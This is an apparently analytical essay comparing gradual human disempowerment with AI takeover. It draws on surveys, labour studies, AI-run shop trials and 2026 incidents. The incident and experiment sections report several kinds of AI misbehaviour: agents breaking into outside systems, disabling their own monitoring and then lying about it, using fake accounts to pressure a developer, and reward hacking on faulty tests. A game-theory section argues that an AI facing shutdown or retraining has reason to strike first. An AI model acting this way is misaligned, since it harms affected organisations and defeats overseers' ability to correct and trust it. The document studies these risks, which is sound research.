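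An economy made up entirely of mines run by obedient AI could still be disastrous for people who own no shares. Dafoe calls it "value erosion" when competition makes people give up something they value, such as privacy or relative equality, to keep up with rivals. The two rival freight owners who each dismissed their managers faced the same pressure.

### Advice that nobody can check

The classifications differ most on the government that follows an AI's advice without checking it. If the advice is excellent and always will be, this is not a takeover for Clarke and Martin, because the AI's goals are desirable. Under the Singapore Consensus it could still be a loss of control, because officials have handed over control and may have no clear way to get it back. Bengio and colleagues would classify it as passive and leave it out of their main discussion of loss of control.

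Now suppose the AI slightly prefers data centres to hospitals, and its advice gradually shifts the national budget. Clarke and Martin would call this a takeover if the AI was making the country's, and ultimately the world's, most consequential decisions. But the officials would see the same stream of plausible reports in both cases and could not check them, so they would not know whether an AI had taken over their government under this definition. A definition based on whether people can regain control is easier for them to apply, since they could try to write one budget without the AI and see what happens.

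For Amadori and colleagues, the answer again depends on how capable the adviser is. If it is superintelligent, the case belongs to the extinction doctrine, where dependence is one way people might lose control. If it is only somewhat better than the finance ministry's economists, the closest match is a problem that Amadori and colleagues discuss under the replacement doctrine: institutions let algorithms make decisions, and nobody can be held responsible for the results. The officials would be equally unable to check the advice in both cases.

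Some of these disagreements arise because the classifications have different purposes. Clarke and Martin wanted to compare stories about misaligned AI, so they had little reason to define a category for AI with good goals. Amadori and colleagues wanted to explain why experts, and perhaps governments, prefer different policies. Other disagreements are substantive, such as whether a well-advised government that cannot check its adviser has lost something important. The answer depends on the value of being able to overrule someone who is usually right, which Sparrow and Luck also disagree about.

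### How likely researchers thought each scenario was

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers at leading organisations for AI safety and governance. They published results the following year. They sent the survey to 135 people, and 75 replied, a response rate of 56%. They asked the researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among several scenarios. The average answers were:

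| Scenario | Average share of the probability |
|---|---|
| A single hostile superintelligence takes control | 16% |
| Christiano's Part II: AI systems that seek influence | 16% |
| Christiano's Part I: AI systems that pursue easily measured goals | 18% |
| War or deliberate misuse | 26% |
| Other scenarios | 25% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. They do not measure how likely a catastrophe is. A researcher who thought there was a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI and agreed with the average split would have given Part I a probability of 1.8%.

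The researchers also disagreed widely, which the average doesn't show. At least one researcher gave each scenario a probability of 70% or more, and 89% of the researchers gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Their confidence in their answers was low, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. More than two-thirds said they now gave the superintelligence scenario a lower probability than when they entered the field, though Carlier, Clarke and Schuett suggest this may be because other scenarios now seemed more likely to happen first.

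Part I is the survey's closest match to gradual disempowerment, but not a good measure of it. The question described people permanently losing "some influence over the future", which is less than losing nearly all of it. It also excluded cases in which the superintelligence scenario or Part II occurred. If displacement weakened society for twenty years and influence-seeking AI then took over, the researchers were supposed to count that as Part II. The 18% therefore leaves out cases in which displacement leads to takeover, which some writers consider the main reason to worry about displacement.

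The survey is also old, with responses that predate ChatGPT by more than two years and the argument by Kulveit and colleagues by more than four. A newer survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), went to 1,090 people with experience or publications in the field, and about 10% replied. Its aims were to find the most persuasive arguments and objections, see where different groups of experts disagree, and test how well they know AI safety theory. None of these aims required respondents to divide the probability of catastrophe among scenarios.

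Well-known experts often give a single probability instead. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a list of these estimates from Wikipedia, ranging from 0% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to over 95% for Yudkowsky. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% includes intentional misuse, so it covers more than an AI escaping human control. Christiano and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton are both listed at 50%, but that number does not show whether they expect a sudden takeover, a slow loss of influence, or one followed by the other.

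## What current AI systems show about each scenario

Experts' probabilities are mostly guesses about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Existing systems do paid work, and some have managed small shops or broken into computers they had no permission to use. Their record supports some premises of each scenario but provides little evidence for or against others.

### Telling the scenarios apart

Suppose an inspector visits the freight company without knowing whether it is version A or version B. In either version, she would find software that books loads, signs contracts and spends money. To tell which version it is, she would have to ask whose goals explain what the software does, who holds the resources, who can revoke the software's authority, and whether anyone still uses that power.

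| Question | Displacement | Independent actor |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goals explain the behaviour? | The owners' goals: new instructions change what the system does | The system's goals: it keeps pursuing an outcome after the owners object |
| Who holds the resources? | The owners | The system, in law or in practice |
| Who can revoke its authority? | The owners, at least formally | Nobody, or only someone stronger than the owners, such as a government |
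| Is that power still used? | Less and less | The owners try to use it and fail |

Company records help least with the last question. A manager who approves 500 recommendations a day and rejects none may have excellent software, or may have stopped reading the recommendations. Airports have a similar problem with the staff who watch X-ray screens, because real weapons are rare, so screening software adds pictures of fake weapons to some scans and records which ones the staff miss. A freight company could likewise add a few deliberately bad recommendations to the real ones. If the manager approved those too, her authority would be only formal.

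### Employment

Most of the evidence on displacement concerns jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers. It compares occupations where AI can do much of the work, such as software development and customer service, with occupations where it can do little. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

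Interest rates also rose in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for this by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes effects shared equally by all of a firm's employees. The pattern remained when they left out technology firms. These checks exclude the most obvious alternative causes, but not every cause that affects young programmers more than young nurses.

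Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, followed 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as adopting AI if it advertised jobs for people to introduce it. From 2023, junior employment at the adopting firms fell relative to other firms, mostly because the adopters hired fewer junior workers, not because they dismissed more. Displacement of this kind would be hard to resist. Unlike the Luddites, graduates who were never hired have no jobs to defend, so they cannot go on strike, and they may never know that software was the reason.

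Other studies find almost no effect. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, but neither pay nor hours changed significantly. The data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of the firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

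These results are compatible. If young workers in the most exposed occupations made up 2% of a workforce, a 13% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about a quarter of a percent, which would hardly show up in a survey of executives. The Danish and American labour markets also differ, and a firm can stop hiring juniors without changing the pay of anyone it already employs.

The larger problem is that the employment data are old. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and the American payroll data end in mid-2025. Even in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take people up to about half an hour. By the middle of the year, METR (2026) reported that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take people weeks. The employment studies therefore measure how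 chatbots affected jobs and provide little evidence about the effect of agents.

Employment figures don't count how many decisions people make or could overturn, so a country's people could lose a great deal of control without any change in those figures. Kulveit and colleagues expect wages to rise before they collapse, which would make early figures look even better.

### Decisions inside AI companies

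Evidence about decisions comes mainly from the companies that build AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, but it based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so people delegated part of the measurement as well as the work. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when a critic listed the 26% among reasons to doubt the company's caution, Amodei replied that it was ordinary business, which is also how displacement would look to the people in charge of it.

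In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes, which was over 90% in September, because a person can steer a change without writing any of it. If an engineer asks for a new feature, rejects the first attempt and accepts the second, AI may still have written every line. The two companies could therefore be at much the same stage. For displacement, the more relevant figure is the other 12% or so of Google DeepMind's changes, which went through without a person steering or contributing.

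People are also handing some of the checking of AI to AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger from the company's own models and includes Claude's review of that assessment. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in the Singapore Consensus that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, so people may struggle to verify the oversight itself. In the freight example, this would be like asking the software whether the manager still read its recommendations.

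Outsiders have found it hard to judge how far the handover has gone. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to put it together. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

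People at the top of AI companies still have authority and use it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which agents misbehaved. This fits Davidson's view that the heads of AI companies would be the last to lose control. The slowdowns are weaker evidence of control over individual decisions, since a director can halt a training run without knowing what the agents have been doing.

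### Businesses run by AI

The best evidence on economic independence comes from trials in which an AI ran a small business. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of Claude managed a snack refrigerator in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The AI chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while employees of Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, which tests AI on practical work, filled the shelves.

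The AI lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, it announced a plan to end discounts, then brought them back within days.

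For a while it also told customers to pay into an account that it had made up and could not have spent money from. An auditor who saw only the message might have suspected version B of the freight company, where the system moves revenue into accounts that the owners cannot reach. Evidence that money has gone missing therefore has to include where it went and whether anyone can use it.

In Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), the business did better than in the first. Newer models had access to records of what each item cost, and Anthropic made them check prices and delivery times before replying to customers. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second AI as chief executive to impose discipline. The chief executive refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight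 times as many. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many of the same blind spots, which would make one a weak safeguard against the other's mistakes.

Customers found other weaknesses. The AI agreed to a contract for future onion deliveries of a kind that American law has banned since 1958, and it offered someone a security job at less than California's minimum wage. It dropped both plans when employees objected. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, it mistook the vote for an election to the post and announced that an employee had won, so the people running the trial took back control. The AI had exceeded its authority several times, but it never resisted when people took that authority away.

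Andon Labs then gave AI systems real premises to manage. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop run by another version of Claude, which hired staff and watched the shop through security cameras. Claude recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after Andon Labs told it to look up an attendance policy it had written and then lost track of. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

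A system based on Google's Gemini ran a café in Stockholm. It arranged electricity, permits for outdoor seating and accounts with wholesalers, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In its first weeks the café took in $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, though some of that went to setup costs. By November customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days, as Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*.

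| Trial | What the AI controlled | Financial result | What people kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Stock, prices, orders | Loss | Physical work, supply of goods |
| Project Vend, second phase | The same, in three cities | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Physical work, payment for purchases |
| San Francisco shop | $100,000, a company card, hiring, prices | No profit by August 2026 | The lease, employment contracts, the final say on dismissals |
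| Stockholm café | $21,000, hiring, orders | No profit by November 2026 | Food preparation and service |

On many days, running the café's AI cost at least as much as the café took in. In Korinek's terms, such a machine does not earn its upkeep. It keeps running because Andon Labs pays for it, and it could not support itself even if the law let it keep all the café's revenue.

These failures may understate what the newest systems could do. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated year of running a vending business, GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of about $15,500 over five attempts, and Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. Simulated customers may be easier to satisfy than real ones, but weaker models ran the shop and the office refrigerator. Retail is also an odd test of whether an AI could support itself, since the same companies already pay for a great deal of AI programming, and an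 AI that had to earn money would probably do it by selling code.

No trial gave an AI money that the AI's owners could not take back, so none tested whether an AI would try to keep it. Anthropic wrote that an AI able to improve itself and earn money unaided would be "a striking new actor in economic and political life".

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for active loss of control, in which an AI undermines people's control over it. The AI needs the capability to undermine control, the propensity to do so, and an opportunity, which depends on where people deploy it and what access they give it. In February 2026 they concluded that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which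 makes propensity harder to measure.

That same month, METR began a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger of rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to a summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments. About 16% of their successes on hard tasks involved cheating. Monitors caught more than 80% of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios.

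METR's finding is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' conclusion. An agent might start an unauthorised copy of itself on a company server and lose it the next day when an engineer notices the bill. Keeping control while people try to recover it requires far more ability. But the pilot study suggests that the other two conditions were already partly in place.

### The incidents of 2026

Real incidents soon added to the evidence on propensity. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).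 Hundreds of OpenAI's agents also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Benton's *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident that severe partly through luck.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly and the connection was real. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic first told Congress that the incidents resulted from the faulty set-up and were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from that statement. Both explanations could be partly right. An agent told to attack a simulated company is doing its job when it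 attacks, but a careful agent might stop if it noticed that the company looked real.

The search for further cases shows how oversight now relies on AI. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four cases. It then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that scan flagged. No team of people could have read that many, so Anthropic had to rely on Claude to look for Claude's misconduct. The search found nothing else as serious.

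In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models could tell they were being tested.

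METR rates the incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and by how deceptive it was. An agent that attacks a real company after being told that it is in a simulation may do serious damage and still score fairly low on both. Two cases that OpenAI described on October 20 are more troubling. Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" persistence taken too far, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

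These cases mainly change the February assessment of propensity and opportunity. Agents do cross clear boundaries outside the laboratory, and companies have given them enough access for this to matter. But in these cases, people found the agents and could still stop them, though sometimes only after months.

### METR's review of the case for safety

Anthropic's argument that its models are safe combines all three conditions. The *Risk Report* claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment throughout their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment existed anyway, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the first two claims.

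Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic claimed, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

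The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR's reason matters more than its agreement, because if limited capability keeps the risk low, the risk will rise as models improve unless something else improves too. Cotra adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to seize control. A model may do well on alignment tests only because training taught it to pass them.

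### Cheating that spreads

An agent's propensities may also depend on the agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. In many of the experiments, agents could see a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

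| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| On a new problem, in the same conversation as an accepted cheat | 70% |
| On a new problem, in the same conversation as an empty record | 32% |
| On a new problem, when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes | 39% |

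The rise from 7% to 33% came from one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included that sentence, while agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread because the rejected code showed other agents how to pass the test.

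In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. Behaviour also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

This looks like a small version of what Christiano describes in Part I of *What failure looks like*. The agents worked towards a measure that had stopped tracking what people wanted, and others learned to do the same from the system's approval. This didn't require any of them to have a plan or want power. The result is also relevant to takeover, because it shows how misbehaviour could spread among many agents that had never agreed to cooperate. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad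 test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work.

### From misbehaviour to a lasting goal

The argument that a capable AI would pursue power requires that the AI care about some outcome for long enough to gain power and use it. Rule-breaking alone doesn't establish this, because an AI may break a rule only to complete the task at hand.

Vaid's results mostly suggest that the agents lacked lasting goals. The agents' behaviour changed with a sentence in the instructions or a label on someone else's code, whereas a system with a lasting goal would pursue the same outcome when circumstances change. When a fresh agent took over, it cheated about as often whether or not a cheat had been accepted in the earlier conversation. On the second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The shopkeepers also had trouble sticking to a purpose, since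 one lost track of its own attendance policy and another forgot what it had ordered.

Poor memory is only partly reassuring. A goal built into a model by training would be present in every copy from the start, so no copy would have to remember it or learn it from another. The habit that did not carry over well to Vaid's fresh agents was picked up in conversation, not built in by training.

Behaviour that made an agent do worse on its present task would be better evidence of a lasting goal. If a programming agent scored worse because it kept copying itself to other servers, trying to score well could not explain the copying. The evidence would be stronger still if copies of the agent did this across unrelated tasks and continued after people had told them to stop. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring come closest, because escaping observation would help with almost any hidden goal,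 but it could also help an agent finish an ordinary task without interruption. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give such agents tasks that monitoring did not slow down and see whether the agents still interfered with it.

Good behaviour in a test would be weak evidence of how AI agents behave elsewhere if they recognised the test. A takeover also might not require a long-standing goal. An agent with enough access could do great damage while pursuing a short-term task, especially if hundreds of other agents copied what it did.

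## Why the two scenarios call for different responses

The shareholders in version A of the freight example could regain their influence by hiring managers and paying them while they learned the business. In version B, new managers would achieve little until somebody took the servers and access codes away from the software. Governments dealing with displacement need ways to keep people fed and in charge even though the AI already does what its owners ask. Preventing a takeover requires AI that will not try to seize power, or that would fail if it tried.

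### Incomes, reserved property and new inventions

Korinek lists three long-run policies for an economy where machines compete with people for land and other scarce inputs: paying people a subsistence income, reserving some property for humans, and steering technological progress.

A subsistence income is a regular payment that covers what a person needs to live. Technology could reduce its cost by making necessities cheaper, but machines competing for farmland could raise food prices. Either way, people would depend on whoever paid them.

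A human reservation would give people restricted property rights. A natural restriction would be a ban on selling the land to machines, since people short of money might otherwise sell it plot by plot. In the earlier numerical example, 100 units of land supported 100 people without machines. If the law reserved 25 units, 25 people could live on them whatever happened on the other 75, or about 33 if machines with four times a person's productivity worked for them in return for upkeep. The reservation would guarantee people a minimum amount of land, but they might have no say over anything outside the reservation.

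Steering means influencing what inventors produce. A government could pay for tools that let a nurse care for more patients, rather than robots that replace nurses, or it could pay for computers that use less energy. It would have to guess years ahead which inventions would help workers, and companies elsewhere could still build the ones that replace them.

### Keeping a say in decisions

An income does not give anyone influence over institutions, so Kulveit and colleagues also propose ways to protect that influence directly. They would start by measuring it. They would add a separate share for AI to the usual division of national income between labour and capital, and track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised, and how complex laws become.

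Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict which assets AI can own, and tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise their work in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a limit reduces a company's profit, the more the company gains by evading it. A country that adopts such limits alone may also fall behind countries whose citizens have less influence.

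Other proposals would help people keep up. They include faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws that people can understand without AI, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. A truck driver's delegate could take part in thousands of public consultations the driver has no time to read. But the driver might check the delegate's work no more closely than the freight managers checked the software's. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

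### Alignment, testing and slower development

Alignment research tries to give AI the goals that people intend. In the leading method, people compare a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, doubt that this will work well for more capable agents. They cite OpenAI's example of a superhuman model that writes a million lines of complicated code, where people could not reliably tell whether the code was safe.

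Outside testing and slower development would give people a better chance to catch what alignment research misses. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), the most prominent current proposal, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and limit how fast AI improves AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

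The wait addresses the "misalignment cycle" that Pistillo and colleagues describe, in which a misaligned model helps to build its successor. It would limit models to about four to six generations a year, giving people time to examine each one. That time would help only if their tests could find misalignment, and METR's review of Anthropic gave reason to doubt that they could.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that these costs are too high for the many small custom models that businesses use. A law limited to the most advanced models would avoid much of this problem. However, VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, because people can download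 them and remove their safeguards. Capture is also a danger in the takeover scenario, as when the freight software in version B paid lobbyists.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised a related doubt about an essay Amodei published in September. He asked whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race while preparing to go public. In a September letter, the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all the leading laboratories to negotiate a common pace that third parties could verify, in addition to government action. Verification would answer part of Karpf's objection, but companies would still set the pace.

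Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, although OpenAI's leaders called for limits of their own on the same day. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

### Trying each remedy on the other problem

Perfect alignment would not stop displacement, and might speed it up. A freight company that fully trusted its software would have less reason to pay managers to check it. VandeHei and Allen quote Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI warning that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

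A basic income would not restrain an AI with its own goals, because it would change neither the AI's chance of seizing power nor what the AI would gain by doing so.

| Remedy | Effect on displacement | Effect on takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Subsistence income | Prevents poverty but not loss of influence | None |
| Property reserved for humans | Protects a minimum while the state enforces it | Little, if the AI can ignore the law |
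| Ban on AI owning assets | Little, since human owners can still replace workers | Closes legal routes to independence, but not theft |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | Preserves skills and influence | Gives AI fewer opportunities |
| Alignment research | May speed it up by making AI more trustworthy | Makes an attempt less likely |
| Outside testing | Little, unless it also measures dependence on AI | Can reveal dangerous abilities or behaviour |
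| Slower development | Gives workers and institutions time to adapt | Gives researchers time to find and fix faults |

Human oversight and slower development help with both problems, so a government could adopt them without deciding which scenario is more likely. The remedies conflict most over whether AI should have legal standing. Kulveit and colleagues would limit the assets it can own, while Salib and Goldstein would let it own property to reduce the danger of violent conflict.

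### Making peace pay better than conflict

Salib and Goldstein consider AI of roughly human ability or somewhat beyond, with goals that conflict with people's. It has some chance of defeating people but could also lose. Under current law it is property. Its owner has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, because a replacement with better goals would be worth more, so the AI has good reason to strike first.

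They treat humans and AIs as two players in a game. "Attack" includes anything humans might do to stop the AIs from pursuing their goals, including retraining. The numbers are illustrative payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking a peaceful opponent yields a payoff of 5,000 instead of 3,000, and attacking an opponent who also attacks yields 1,000 instead of 0. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if both had kept the peace. Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

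Salib and Goldstein show that a right not to be deleted could solve the problem with these numbers. Suppose humans still made the AIs work for them but treated them well enough to leave them 1,500. The AIs would do better than the 1,000 they would get from fighting, and humans would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a successful lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could give the AIs more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since every improvement for the AIs would leave less for humans.

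Trade is different because both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. A court could enforce a contract for one vaccine, but not a treaty against attacking, because the court might not survive a breach. The AI would also need property rights to keep its payment and the right to sue anyone who damaged its property. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, each has gained 5,001 after 1,667 deals, slightly more than a successful attack would have brought.

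This calculation treats distant gains as equal to immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just require more deals, but strong enough discounting would defeat the argument. If each deal were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even endless trade would be worth only 3,000. With one deal a day, trade would beat attack only if the AI discounted gains a year away by less than about 20%. Thousands of deals a day would make this condition much easier to meet.

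Trust matters too, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If lasting trade were worth 6,000 to each side, a side would do better by trading only if it put the chance of an attack below 50%. If trade were worth 10,000, that limit would rise to about 83%. Legal rights could help by showing that humans intended to cooperate.

There is some evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two sides had similar abilities, and neither could do without human workers.

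### What people would have to sell

The scheme fails if people eventually have nothing that AIs want. Salib and Goldstein think people could keep selling their labour even if AIs were better at every task. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour comes out ahead by paying an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip to search for prime numbers.

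If energy were the bottleneck instead, the AI would do better to maintain the servers itself and take the electricity that people were using. The outcome depends largely on whether the machines' scarcest resource is also one that people need, as in Korinek's model. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not protect people if human labour were no longer valuable to AIs.

Salib and Goldstein would pair AI rights with duties, to keep AIs from becoming powerful enough to do without people. The law could forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, or from buying weapons or political influence. They would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely, because millions of coordinated copies could upset the balance of power. A court could fine an AI that broke these rules, since an AI with rights would have money to lose. They expect rights to make no difference if an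 AI is strong enough to defeat humans easily.

### Relying on law more than shared values

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compared choosing robots to choosing immigrants. A country might like immigrants to share its tastes, but it mainly needs them to be productive and law-abiding enough to keep the peace. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he added that people have long used trade, contracts, law and treaties to live peacefully with others who think and behave differently.

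Hanson did not expect people to remain useful forever. In a passage that the Foresight Institute reproduced, he compared people in an era of vastly more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and mostly needs the local people to respect property rights. If the robots used the same law among themselves as with humans, robbing the retired humans could weaken the robots' own legal protections, so people might live comfortably on what they owned.

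Unlike Salib and Goldstein's, this argument does not require human labour to be valuable, but it assumes that robots cannot use the law to protect their own property without also protecting people's. A few factions of AI systems could instead agree to respect one another's property and exclude people, as in the worse version of Kokotajlo's scenario.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that shared values would in principle be far better than trade. A person gains a lot by trading with the world economy, but would gain much more if the economy's main goal were to please them. Hanson's approach is more attractive if nobody knows how to give AI such a goal, and law could still be a useful backup if alignment only partly succeeds.

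### Objections to legal standing

Property rights for AI could speed up displacement. Davidson saw no competitive pressure to let AIs keep their earnings, but Salib and Goldstein's proposal would give AIs a legal right to keep them. People might avoid a war and grow richer while their share of the economy shrank. Salib and Goldstein could count this as a success, since they set out to prevent violent conflict, but Kulveit and colleagues could consider it relative disempowerment.

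Salib and Goldstein reply to a different worry, that rights might help an AI become unbeatable. In their model, such an AI would attack anyway if it had no rights, so granting rights would at worst delay the conflict. Carlsmith's account gives reason to doubt that it would certainly attack, since even an AI without rights might do better to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein expect rights to bring little safety benefit when people can reliably control the AI. Legislators would therefore have to recognise when AI was becoming hard to control, and current tests might not detect this.

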